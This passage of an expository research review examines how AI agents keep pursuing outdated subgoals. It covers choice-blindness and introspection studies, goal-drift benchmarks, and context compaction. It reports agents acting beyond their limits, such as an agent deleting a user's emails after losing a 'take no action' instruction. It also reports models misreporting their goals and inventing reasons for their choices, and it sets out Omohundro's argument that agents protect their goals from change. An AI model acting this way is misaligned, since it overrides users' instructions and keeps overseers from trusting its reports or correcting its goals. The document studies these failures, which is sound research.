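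5. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

An agent that looks for its leftover goals by pure logic could make a similar mistake. Suppose it can prove that the simulation is still on. Then the statement "if the simulation is off, I release the machines" counts as true, whatever the agent would really do. To find out what it would do, the agent would have to run itself, or a copy, on the case where the simulation is off.

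These results still allow an agent to record why it adopted a goal. When it reserves the machines, it has access to both the parent goal and the belief linking the reservation to that goal, so it can write them down without predicting or proving anything about itself. Wang's NARS drops these links to save memory, but that is a design choice. The note may later become inaccurate, for example if a nightly script takes over the reservation, but it will still record where the goal came from.

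### People who explain choices they did not make

People seldom keep such notes, and they may not notice that anything is missing, because they can usually think of a plausible reason for what they did when someone asks. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. They described differences between the pairs instead.

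Critics such as Smith and Miller (1978) objected that this is an unfair test of self-knowledge. The effect of position becomes visible only when an experimenter compares many people's choices, whereas each participant chose once. Someone who looked at the pairs from left to right and liked the last one best may have described her thinking accurately without knowing that the last item tends to win. The experiment shows that people can miss a cause of their own choice and confidently offer another, but not that they never know their reasons.

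Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by changing the outcome of a choice. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had turned down. The researchers call this "choice blindness". In a later experiment on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed 33% to 50% of the changes, which suggests people keep better track of opinions they care about.

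Wu ran a version with 50 people who compared pairs of AI responses, the kind of comparison developers use to learn rewards. Each participant saw four swaps, in which the response they had rejected replaced the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

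The main criticism of these experiments is that some people may notice a swap and keep quiet. Wu cites pupil-size measurements that suggest covert awareness in some cases. In Wu's own experiment, nine people who hadn't objected to any swap later described the trick in a questionnaire. Some of the justifications also fitted the original choice better than the swapped one. The figures of 13% and 9% may therefore understate how often people notice. But a reason made up out of politeness would mislead a listener as much as one given by someone who hadn't noticed the swap.

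When an agent has a leftover goal, inventing a reason for it is worse than admitting that it doesn't know the reason. If the agent in charge of the cluster says it doesn't know why it is holding 200 machines, someone will probably investigate and find the cancelled simulation. But if it says the machines are a buffer for busy periods, the goal seems to serve a larger one, so nobody investigates and the machines stay reserved.

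An invented reason can also become a real one. Wu cites experiments in which people's later choices of faces followed the swapped preference, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. An agent that writes "buffer for busy periods" in its notes might likewise start to keep the machines for that purpose. The goal would then no longer be leftover, but the agent would have its new reason only because somebody asked for one.

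### What language models can report about what they want

Researchers can test self-knowledge more directly in language models, because they can train a preference into a model without describing it and then ask the model about it. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) found that models could describe several habits they had acquired this way. Some had learned to choose risky gambles, some to write insecure code, and some to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a particular word without using it itself.

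Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran all three set-ups on openly available models and measured the share of answers about the model's own behaviour that correctly reflected its training. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share was 100% for risky gambles, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for two target words in the game. A much smaller change, confined to one layer of the network, gave similar shares for gambles and code and somewhat lower ones for the game, as did adding a *steering vector* (a fixed pattern of numbers) to the model's internal activity.

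These results concern a model's preferences and are easy to overinterpret. One of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" If a single push towards risk explains nearly all of the change in the model, that push could make it both choose the gamble and answer "risk", without the model representing anything about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the steering vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, which is evidence against a general ability to introspect.

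A stricter test needs preferences that a model can neither guess nor blurt out. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used 100 fictional characters, each with random preferences about some kind of product. For "Gregor Samsa" and washing machines, for example, the worth of a machine is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where the x's are five features, such as noise and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the p's are how much Samsa cares about them. In training, the model saw only pairs of machines and which one Samsa would choose. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, Atkinson and colleagues asked it to state the p's.

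They compared the preferences implied by the model's choices with its true preferences and with the ones it reported. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. Early in training, the implied preferences already had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but only 0.25 with the reported ones. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. So for part of its training, the model acted on preferences that it mostly could not report.

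That model had 32 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Smaller models in the same family also learned to choose well but did not become good at reporting their preferences, and two ended up tending to report the opposite of what they chose. The preferences' location in the network seems to matter. As the 32-billion-parameter model's reports improved, its preferences moved to earlier layers. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words. If so, an agent might be unable to report a goal just because of where training stored it.

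Models may also know something about themselves that outsiders do not. Binder and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2024), trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a conflicting result by Song and colleagues, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

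In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know how they tend to behave. They used nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in each subject when a user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates. Across all the evaluations, the average correlation between predictions and behaviour was only 0.04.

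Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. A model's answers also fitted the behaviour of other models almost as well as its own. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were theirs. However, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points below those of a generic agent.

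Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who seem to report the cause of their own behavior are often applying a common theory of why anyone would behave that way. Blandfort and Pawar similarly suspect that models have learned from text how AI assistants behave in general.

These findings are compatible with the much better reports that Atkinson and colleagues obtained. Their model was trained intensively on a small set of precise preferences, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single run of the network contains no representation of such a rate. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before. An agent can easily report a goal in its task list because it can read the list, but a goal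 that training has spread across many situations may be as hard to report as these rates.

### Noticing an internal state

Another group of experiments asks whether a model can notice what is happening inside it at the moment. They concern how a system works, and bear on its goals only indirectly. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the best-known of them in 2025. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the method:

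1. Record a model's internal activity when someone asks it to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it.
3. On some trials, add the pattern to its activity.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported the injection and named the right word. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the production models Lindsey tested gave a false alarm in 100 trials.

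In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 words on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined a smaller open model, Gemma 3, and traced the parts of the network involved. The success rates depend heavily on where and how strongly the researchers inject the pattern, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

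| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% or more | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same model with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

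The last two rows suggest that a model's failure to report anything is weak evidence that it has nothing to report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes the difference to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts or inner states. But training also seems to produce the ability to detect injections. Before it, Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

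The models detected injections more often than they identified what had been injected. When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants guessed at their own reasons. Some of the reported detections may come from a tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen said it felt that it had hands in 29% of trials, although it reported noticing injected thoughts more often.

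The models may be detecting that something is unusual, rather than recognising an injection specifically. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they steered a model towards a concept by wording the prompt differently, without altering its internal activity. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels based on their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so success on those tests does not require introspection.

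A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed what a model did. Researchers could read the state from the model's activity, and with training the model could name it without error. Without that training, the model reported it no more often than in matched controls, except in one test where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. A leftover goal could go unreported in the same way, although nobody knows whether goals from ordinary training behave like injected states.

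### Knowing why

An agent's knowledge of why it has a goal matters most for leftover goals, and researchers have tested this kind of self-knowledge least. The closest experiments ask models why they gave their answers.

In one experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Although Lindsey had planted the intention it claimed, the model seems to have used its earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word, which people in the choice-blindness experiments usually failed to do.

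Like the people with the stockings, language models invent reasons for their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the correct answer in every example was the first option. Models learned to choose the first option, but when asked to explain an answer, they generally gave other reasons and did not mention its position.

In a version of the choice-blindness test, Wu calmly told each of fifteen models that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. But the models could still see their earlier explanations. When Wu had them state a choice without explaining it, four became significantly more likely to accept the false account, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected it almost every time. Some models therefore seem to defend a choice by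 rereading their reasons, which an agent could not do if its notes on those reasons had been deleted.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, test most directly whether a model can report the reasons for its answers. They gave a model a question and a user's suggested answer, and asked whether it had relied on the suggestion. They then removed the suggestion and sampled four new answers. When the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if at most one of the new answers matched it, and as not influential if at least three did.

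Each model's score is its *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often it credits a suggestion that changed its answer and how often it correctly leaves out one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.50. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential suggestions but also 23% of the others, so it scored (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. None of the other ten frontier models did better. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so it scored only 0.53. The remaining nine credited just 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions.

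Training can make models much better at reporting whether they relied on a suggestion. Zhou and colleagues trained four open models on their own answers, after correcting what those answers said about reliance, and raised their scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The result depended on which statement they corrected. A model trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning scored 0.74 there, but 0.50 in the final answer that a user reads. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the improved models introspect. A model could learn which kinds of question make it follow suggestions without detecting the influence in a particular case.

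These experiments concern the reason for a single answer, while the suggestion is still in the model's context. The reason for a goal may be weeks old and no longer on record. None of the experiments tests a system's explanation of why it has a goal by removing the parent goal. Measurements of goal drift and audits for hidden goals do not show whether such explanations are correct either, since they mainly identify which goals a system acts on.

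An experimenter could adapt Zhou and colleagues' method by giving an agent the simulation to run, letting it decide to reserve the machines, and later asking what the reservation was for. In some runs, the experimenter would also cancel the simulation and check whether the agent kept the machines. If it kept them and still answered "for the simulation", the agent would be right about where the goal came from but wrong about what supports it now.

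## Do today's language-model agents do this?

Language-model agents often keep pursuing a temporary goal after it has served its purpose, though newer models do so less than older ones. It is harder to tell what this behavior shows about their goals, because in all the experiments so far, the temporary goal was written in the agent's *context* (the instructions, messages and earlier actions it can read while it works). An agent that carries on may only be imitating its earlier actions.

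Nobody has run the exact test of cancelling the simulation and checking whether the agent keeps the machines. In some related experiments, the agent achieves the temporary goal, so pursuing it further no longer serves the parent goal. In others, somebody withdraws or replaces a goal partway through. In other cases, the goals stay the same, but an instruction is far back in the context or has dropped out of it.

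### When the temporary goal has been achieved

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested models by putting them in charge of investments at a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. The agent's lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. But it first had to maximise profit until the fund had $5 billion under management, because a fund of that size could make large environmental investments. Profit was therefore the child goal and low emissions the parent goal. Once the fund reached $5 billion, the agent was supposed to put its whole budget into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it held. Nobody told it when the fund had reached $5 billion, so it had to keep checking the fund's size.

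Each step of the simulation was one quarter, in which the agent received a budget, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. The researchers fixed the length of the profit phase in advance at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters. The 64-quarter phase produced about 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The researchers also made sure that the agent ended the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in high-profit stocks, and then followed it for ten more quarters.

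They measured drift in two ways. Both compare the agent with a baseline run in which it had only the emissions goal and started with no stocks. The score for action concerns how the agent spends its budget:

drift through action = F₀ − F₁

F is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into low-emission stocks. F₀ is that share in the baseline run, and F₁ is the share in the ten quarters after the profit phase. If the agent invests 80% this way in the baseline and 60% afterwards, it scores 0.2. The score for inaction concerns what the agent fails to sell:

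drift through inaction = H₁ − H₀

H is the share of the portfolio in high-profit stocks at the end of the run, and H₀ is the same share in the baseline. An agent that ends with 35% in such stocks, against 5% in the baseline, scores 0.3. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and negative results count as 0. An agent that spends all its new money correctly but never sells anything scores 0 for action but can still score high for inaction.

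The four models, all from 2024, differed widely:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. It drifted slightly through inaction, and only in the hardest conditions.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift through action when nothing else pushed it towards profit, but its drift through inaction grew as the profit phase got longer.
- GPT-4o drifted substantially. After 32 or 64 quarters without outside pressure, it scored worse than Haiku on both measures.
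- GPT-4o mini drifted most, and did so substantially after only 16 quarters.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Arike and colleagues suggest that language models may share a human tendency to treat failing to act differently from acting. The agent on the cluster also fits this pattern, since it crosses the simulation off its list but leaves the machines reserved.

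An agent that never looked up the size of the fund would also score as drifting, although it would only be misinformed. But at least one agent clearly knew the fund's size. In a published transcript, it confirms that the fund holds $5.3 billion and notes that it is in the emissions phase. It then plans to put half its budget into two oil companies, and fails only because their stocks are not for sale that quarter.

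That agent was also under pressure. In half of the goal-switching conditions, the researchers added news stories and emails that favoured profit, for example from a pension fund that could not pay its retirees. These messages were most effective when they appealed to the model's helpfulness. An agent that follows them may have a new reason to seek profit, just as a forecasting job can give the reserved machines a new use. The runs without pressure are therefore better evidence of leftover goals. Drift was lower in those runs, but three of the four models still showed it.

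At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent to state the goal it was following. The models that drifted more also named a drifted goal more often, and Sonnet never named one. Without pressure, nearly all the drifted answers mixed the two goals. In some conditions, though, Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o but misreported its goal more often. These answers are also weaker evidence about self-knowledge than the introspection experiments aim to provide, because an agent could work out its goal by rereading its own trades. In one run, the question seems to have helped GPT-4o, which stated the emissions goal, pointed out that it still held two heavy emitters, and recommended selling them.

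For each agent and condition, all 20 runs continued from the same recorded profit phase, so anything unusual in that recording would have affected all of them. The researchers also found their market too simple to test the best models and advised against using it to compare future ones.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used it anyway, with changes, and found that newer models were much steadier. Between December 2025 and February 2026 they tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They reversed the goals, so that the agent first minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then maximised profit. They also scored drift quarter by quarter:

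drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

S is the money in stocks that suit the lasting goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total. When an agent has invested everything, the score is the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Unlike the older scores, this one lets an agent recover fully from an early mistake.

The newer models consistently recognised that the first phase was over, and most drifted little in the next ten quarters. The exceptions after 32 quarters were Qwen3 and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed to identify the right goal but did not pursue it fully. In one run, Qwen3 noted that profit was now its sole objective and named two slow-growing green stocks as prime candidates for sale. It kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions also covered reallocating existing investments.

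Qwen3's answer looks like a correct self-report, so the agreement between reports and behaviour that Arike and colleagues found does not hold for every model. Unclear instructions might explain some failures to sell. Menon and colleagues compared their instructions with the older wording, which did not mention existing investments. The clearer version helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but helped most other models little or not at all.

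Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent decides the order in which patients are seen in a hospital emergency department. It had to put the sickest patients first until 5 p.m. and insured patients first after that. All the models recognised the change, but several, including GPT-5-mini, drifted more than they had in the stock-market simulation. This is weak evidence of a goal left over from the earlier instruction, because a model may favour the sickest patients whatever its instructions are. The researchers list such preferences among the possible explanations for the differences between the two simulations.

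### When somebody withdraws or replaces the goal

Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when the original goal is removed. They had an agent trade for profit for 15 quarters, then edited its original instructions to call for low emissions and let it continue for 10 more. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually succeeded.

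Profit was the final goal in this test, so any leftover goals would be the smaller ones that served it, such as holding shares in BP. But an agent that failed to switch may not have noticed the edit, since no message announced it and the whole transcript still reflected the old goal. One Sonnet run with extended reasoning noticed the conflict and concluded that it had been violating its instructions all along. The test therefore measures whether an agent follows its instructions or its history when the two conflict, which isn't quite the same as whether it drops a goal when it knows the reason for that goal is gone.

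In ordinary use, people usually say when they have changed their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with 125 tasks that a program or another model can mark, including coding, maths, database queries and summaries. The researchers turned each task into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. For example, the user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another. The researchers included a constraint that the user later withdraws only if still obeying it would change the mark. The table shows the share of fully correct answers when the model received the final task in a single message and after the hardest conversations.

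| Model | Final task in one message | After many changes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 18.4% | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 20.0% | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 26.4% | 36.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 23.2% | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 22.4% | 38.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 20.0% | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 19.2% | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 23.2% | 36.0 |

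Long conversations could lower scores even if the user never changed anything. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final task in the first message, then added confirmations that nothing had changed until the conversation had as many turns as the one with real changes. Counting partial credit, the model scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with padding and 0.469 with real changes. Length therefore explains only 0.044 of the 0.309 drop. In maths, however, padding lowered the score as much as the changes did.

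These losses don't measure how often agents kept leftover goals. When a user deleted a requirement, the agents often correctly left it out of the answer. When a user replaced a value, a common mistake in one group of tasks was to put the new value in the wrong place. The users also withdrew the requirement itself, which is like telling the agent to release the machines. A leftover goal is more likely when the user cancels only the simulation and the agent has to work out that it should cancel the reservation too.

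Zhang and colleagues do describe that danger. An agent may already have drawn conclusions or made plans from a requirement that the user later withdraws. These can remain in the conversation, or in a summary of it, because nothing about them looks wrong. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, but they built StateForge to fix it. After each user message, a separate model updates a list of the requirements that still apply, removing whatever the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The agent sees the new list just before it answers.

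On a set of conversations of medium difficulty, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two existing tools that summarise the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. When the researchers supplied a perfectly accurate list of the requirements, the score rose to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 it scored when given a single message. So the old conversation seems to interfere even when the agent has the correct requirements.

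It is unclear whether StateForge works because it removes outdated conclusions. In a rerun, a plain recap with a similar computing budget scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. In another test, on tasks such as deliveries and travel, having the user restate the final request was enough to remove the loss.

### When an instruction is far back or missing

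Distance from the instructions causes little drift by itself. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token, so the instructions were just as far back but the agent had no history of seeking profit. Drift fell substantially for every model, except for Haiku's drift through inaction. Zhang and colleagues' results with padded conversations also suggest that distance alone has little effect.

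An instruction can also disappear altogether. When a long task fills the context, most agent software asks a model to summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary alone. Developers call this *compaction*. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described losing an instruction this way (quoted in full in Willison, 2026). She had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox, she wrote, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone.

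Yue herself attributes what happened to compaction. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but was not sure whether she had missed one.

A controlled experiment makes her explanation plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and a similar instruction. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

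When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. A summary can change the task as well as drop a condition on it. In one session, the summary turned the request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

Stronger models also lose instructions this way. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the summary omitted about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In sessions with real users, summaries dropped rules on how to work or what to avoid about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

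In these cases, the agent continues a task after losing a condition on it, but the reason for the task still holds. Yue, for example, wanted a tidier inbox throughout. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) would class the missing instruction as "commitment drift", which it distinguishes from "binding drift", where the goal is still in the context but the model loses track of what it refers to.

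A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came closer to removing the reasons themselves. Normally the agent can reread its earlier reasoning and see why it made each change. In March 2026 Anthropic released an update meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the bug made the software keep clearing it at every turn. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the agent kept working, but "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools before Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

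The agent had lost part of its self-model, but its goals were not leftover, because the users still wanted their programs. To test whether the loss also produces leftover goals, researchers would have to clear an agent's reasoning, cancel the task behind one of its subgoals, and compare it with an agent that could still read why it had adopted the subgoal.

### Are the agents only copying themselves?

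Language models are very good at continuing a pattern. After 32 quarters of buying oil stocks, a model may buy more simply because the transcript is full of such purchases, whether or not it still has any goal of making a profit.

Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing everything the agent had written or done in the profit phase with meaningless strings. Agents drifted more afterwards when their context contained more of these strings. A leftover profit goal can't explain that, because these histories contained no pursuit of profit. An agent that just repeated the strings would never trade and would get the highest possible drift score. The models' scores tended to rise and fall with their scores in the original experiment, but each comparison had only five data points and most were not statistically significant. The researchers call the result suggestive.

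To test whether large portfolios were simply harder to manage, they also cleared the agent's context at the end of the profit phase, leaving only its instructions and its portfolio. Drift no longer grew significantly with the length of the profit phase, so the growth in the original experiment seems to have come from the transcript.

The strongest evidence for copying comes from agents that took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini trade under pressure for 30 quarters, during which it drifted away from profit, and then had newer models continue from its transcript. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning had not drifted at all when they traded from the start, but after taking over they adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and often made it worse. They must have picked it up from the transcript or from the continuing pressure, which had not made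 them drift before. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the models took over after a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

Weak obedience to instructions is a less convincing explanation. Qwen3 was among the models most easily influenced by a transcript, yet it followed the original instructions more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family when a user's message openly contradicted them.

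The agents that bought the right stocks but kept the wrong ones may have copied a general habit of buying without selling. If they had copied their specific past purchases, they would have gone on buying the wrong stocks. An agent that starts with no stocks and pursues one goal for 32 quarters has many reasons to buy and few to sell, so its transcript probably contains many more purchases than sales. It could change which stocks it buys and still keep buying without selling.

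Models can also copy something that looks a lot like a goal. In one run of the test with edited instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that two familiar stocks were unavailable. It ranked the six on offer by expected growth and put its budget into the best two. It was applying its old standard to a new list, not just repeating old trades. When a model copies a standard for choosing, and not just particular actions, the difference between imitation and a leftover goal is small.

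An experiment based on outcome devaluation could still distinguish an agent that copies its earlier trades from one that still pursues profit. Once the fund has reached $5 billion, the oil stocks could start losing money while airline stocks, which also have high emissions, start to grow. The first agent would keep buying oil, while the second would switch to airlines. An agent that had returned to its lasting goal would buy neither.

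On current evidence, copying probably explains much of the measured drift. This makes the drift easier to fix, since clearing the transcript removes a goal that exists only there. But unlike a leftover goal in a single mind, this drift can spread when one agent passes its notes to the next.

### What a test of goals in the weights would need

All of these agents received their goals in writing. Arike and colleagues did not study goals that a model acquires in training, and recommend that others do. Clearing the context would not remove a goal stored in a model's weights, and the model might have no record of where the goal came from.

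Such an experiment needs a child goal that is useful for only one thing. Reserving machines would be a poor choice, because spare machines are useful for almost any task. Suppose instead that a company has an old billing system that can only read dates as day numbers, so that 14 February is 045. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Train a model to keep the billing system working, in such a way that it learns to convert dates for that purpose.
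2. Check that the conversion is instrumental. Tell the model in a prompt that the billing system can now read ordinary dates. If it goes on converting them, training has already made conversion a goal in its own right, as with the keys in Keys and Chests.
3. Remove the parent goal by training the model on the news that the company has scrapped the billing system, without mentioning dates.
4. Give the model new tasks that involve dates, with no examples of conversion in its context. Make conversion cost extra work, and sometimes take away the usual tool for it.

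If the model still converts dates in the last step, it cannot be copying its context. If it also finds another way to convert them when the tool is missing, it is doing more than repeating a habit. A second model should get the same training, except that in the third step it learns that the company has scrapped an unrelated system. If both models then convert dates equally often, losing the reason for the conversion has made no difference to the first model. The researchers could also vary how long they train the conversion, as Adams varied the number of rewarded lever presses.

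The hardest part would be showing that the parent goal is gone. A model can learn to say that the company has scrapped the billing system and still act as if it were running. The researchers would need to train several other habits that serve only the billing system, such as checking every night that it is online, and see whether the model drops them. If it keeps them all, the parent goal may have survived the training. If it drops the nightly check but keeps converting dates, the conversion is probably a leftover goal.

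## Can we still predict a system that rewrites itself?

In the billing-system experiment, researchers would change the model from outside. A *self-modifying system* can change its own code, weights, memory or stated goals. Many language-model agents already do this in a small way when they edit their own memory files. After enough rewrites, little of the original program may be left. An observer might still be able to predict what the system will do, provided its goals stay the same.

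### Why an agent might keep its goals

The best-known argument that goals will stay the same comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent chooses actions by predicting their results and rating those results by its goals.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions it can take.
3. It rates that action, like any other, by the goals it has now.
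4. It can foresee that with different goals it would later work towards something else.
5. Its present goals would then probably go unachieved, so it gives the change a low rating and does not make it.

Suppose that on 1 March the agent on the cluster could replace its goal of finishing the simulation with the goal of keeping its job list short. If it keeps its current goal, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing the simulation. If it swaps, the chance falls to 0.05, because the quickest way to shorten the list is to delete the simulation. If a finished simulation is worth 100, keeping the goal is worth 90 and swapping is worth 5. A short list adds nothing to the value of swapping, because it is not yet the agent's goal.

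If this argument is right, an observer who knows an agent's final goals at the start can still predict a great deal about it, even if it rewrites itself into code that nobody can read. Its final goals will be the same, and the observer can work out roughly how its instrumental goals will change with circumstances.

Omohundro concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from change, although a few would want to change them. For example, an agent might benefit from coming to hate giving in to blackmail, if potential blackmailers could see the change. He called the tendency to protect goals a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

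The argument applies to whatever the agent treats as a final goal, including a goal that became final by mistake. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and write them down as explicit utility functions. This could be risky for an agent that no longer knows the reasons for some of what it has done. If it finds 200 reserved machines and no note about them, it might list the reservation as a final goal. It would then protect the reservation through every later rewrite, for the same reason it protects its other final goals.

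### Three agents that can change their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both what to do in the world and which program, or utility function, will select its next action. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent multiplies the utility of the next step by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, the utility of the step after that by γ², and so on.

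They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent rates the future by the goals it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent rates the future by its present goals but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent rates the future by its present goals and foresees that a changed version of itself will choose differently.

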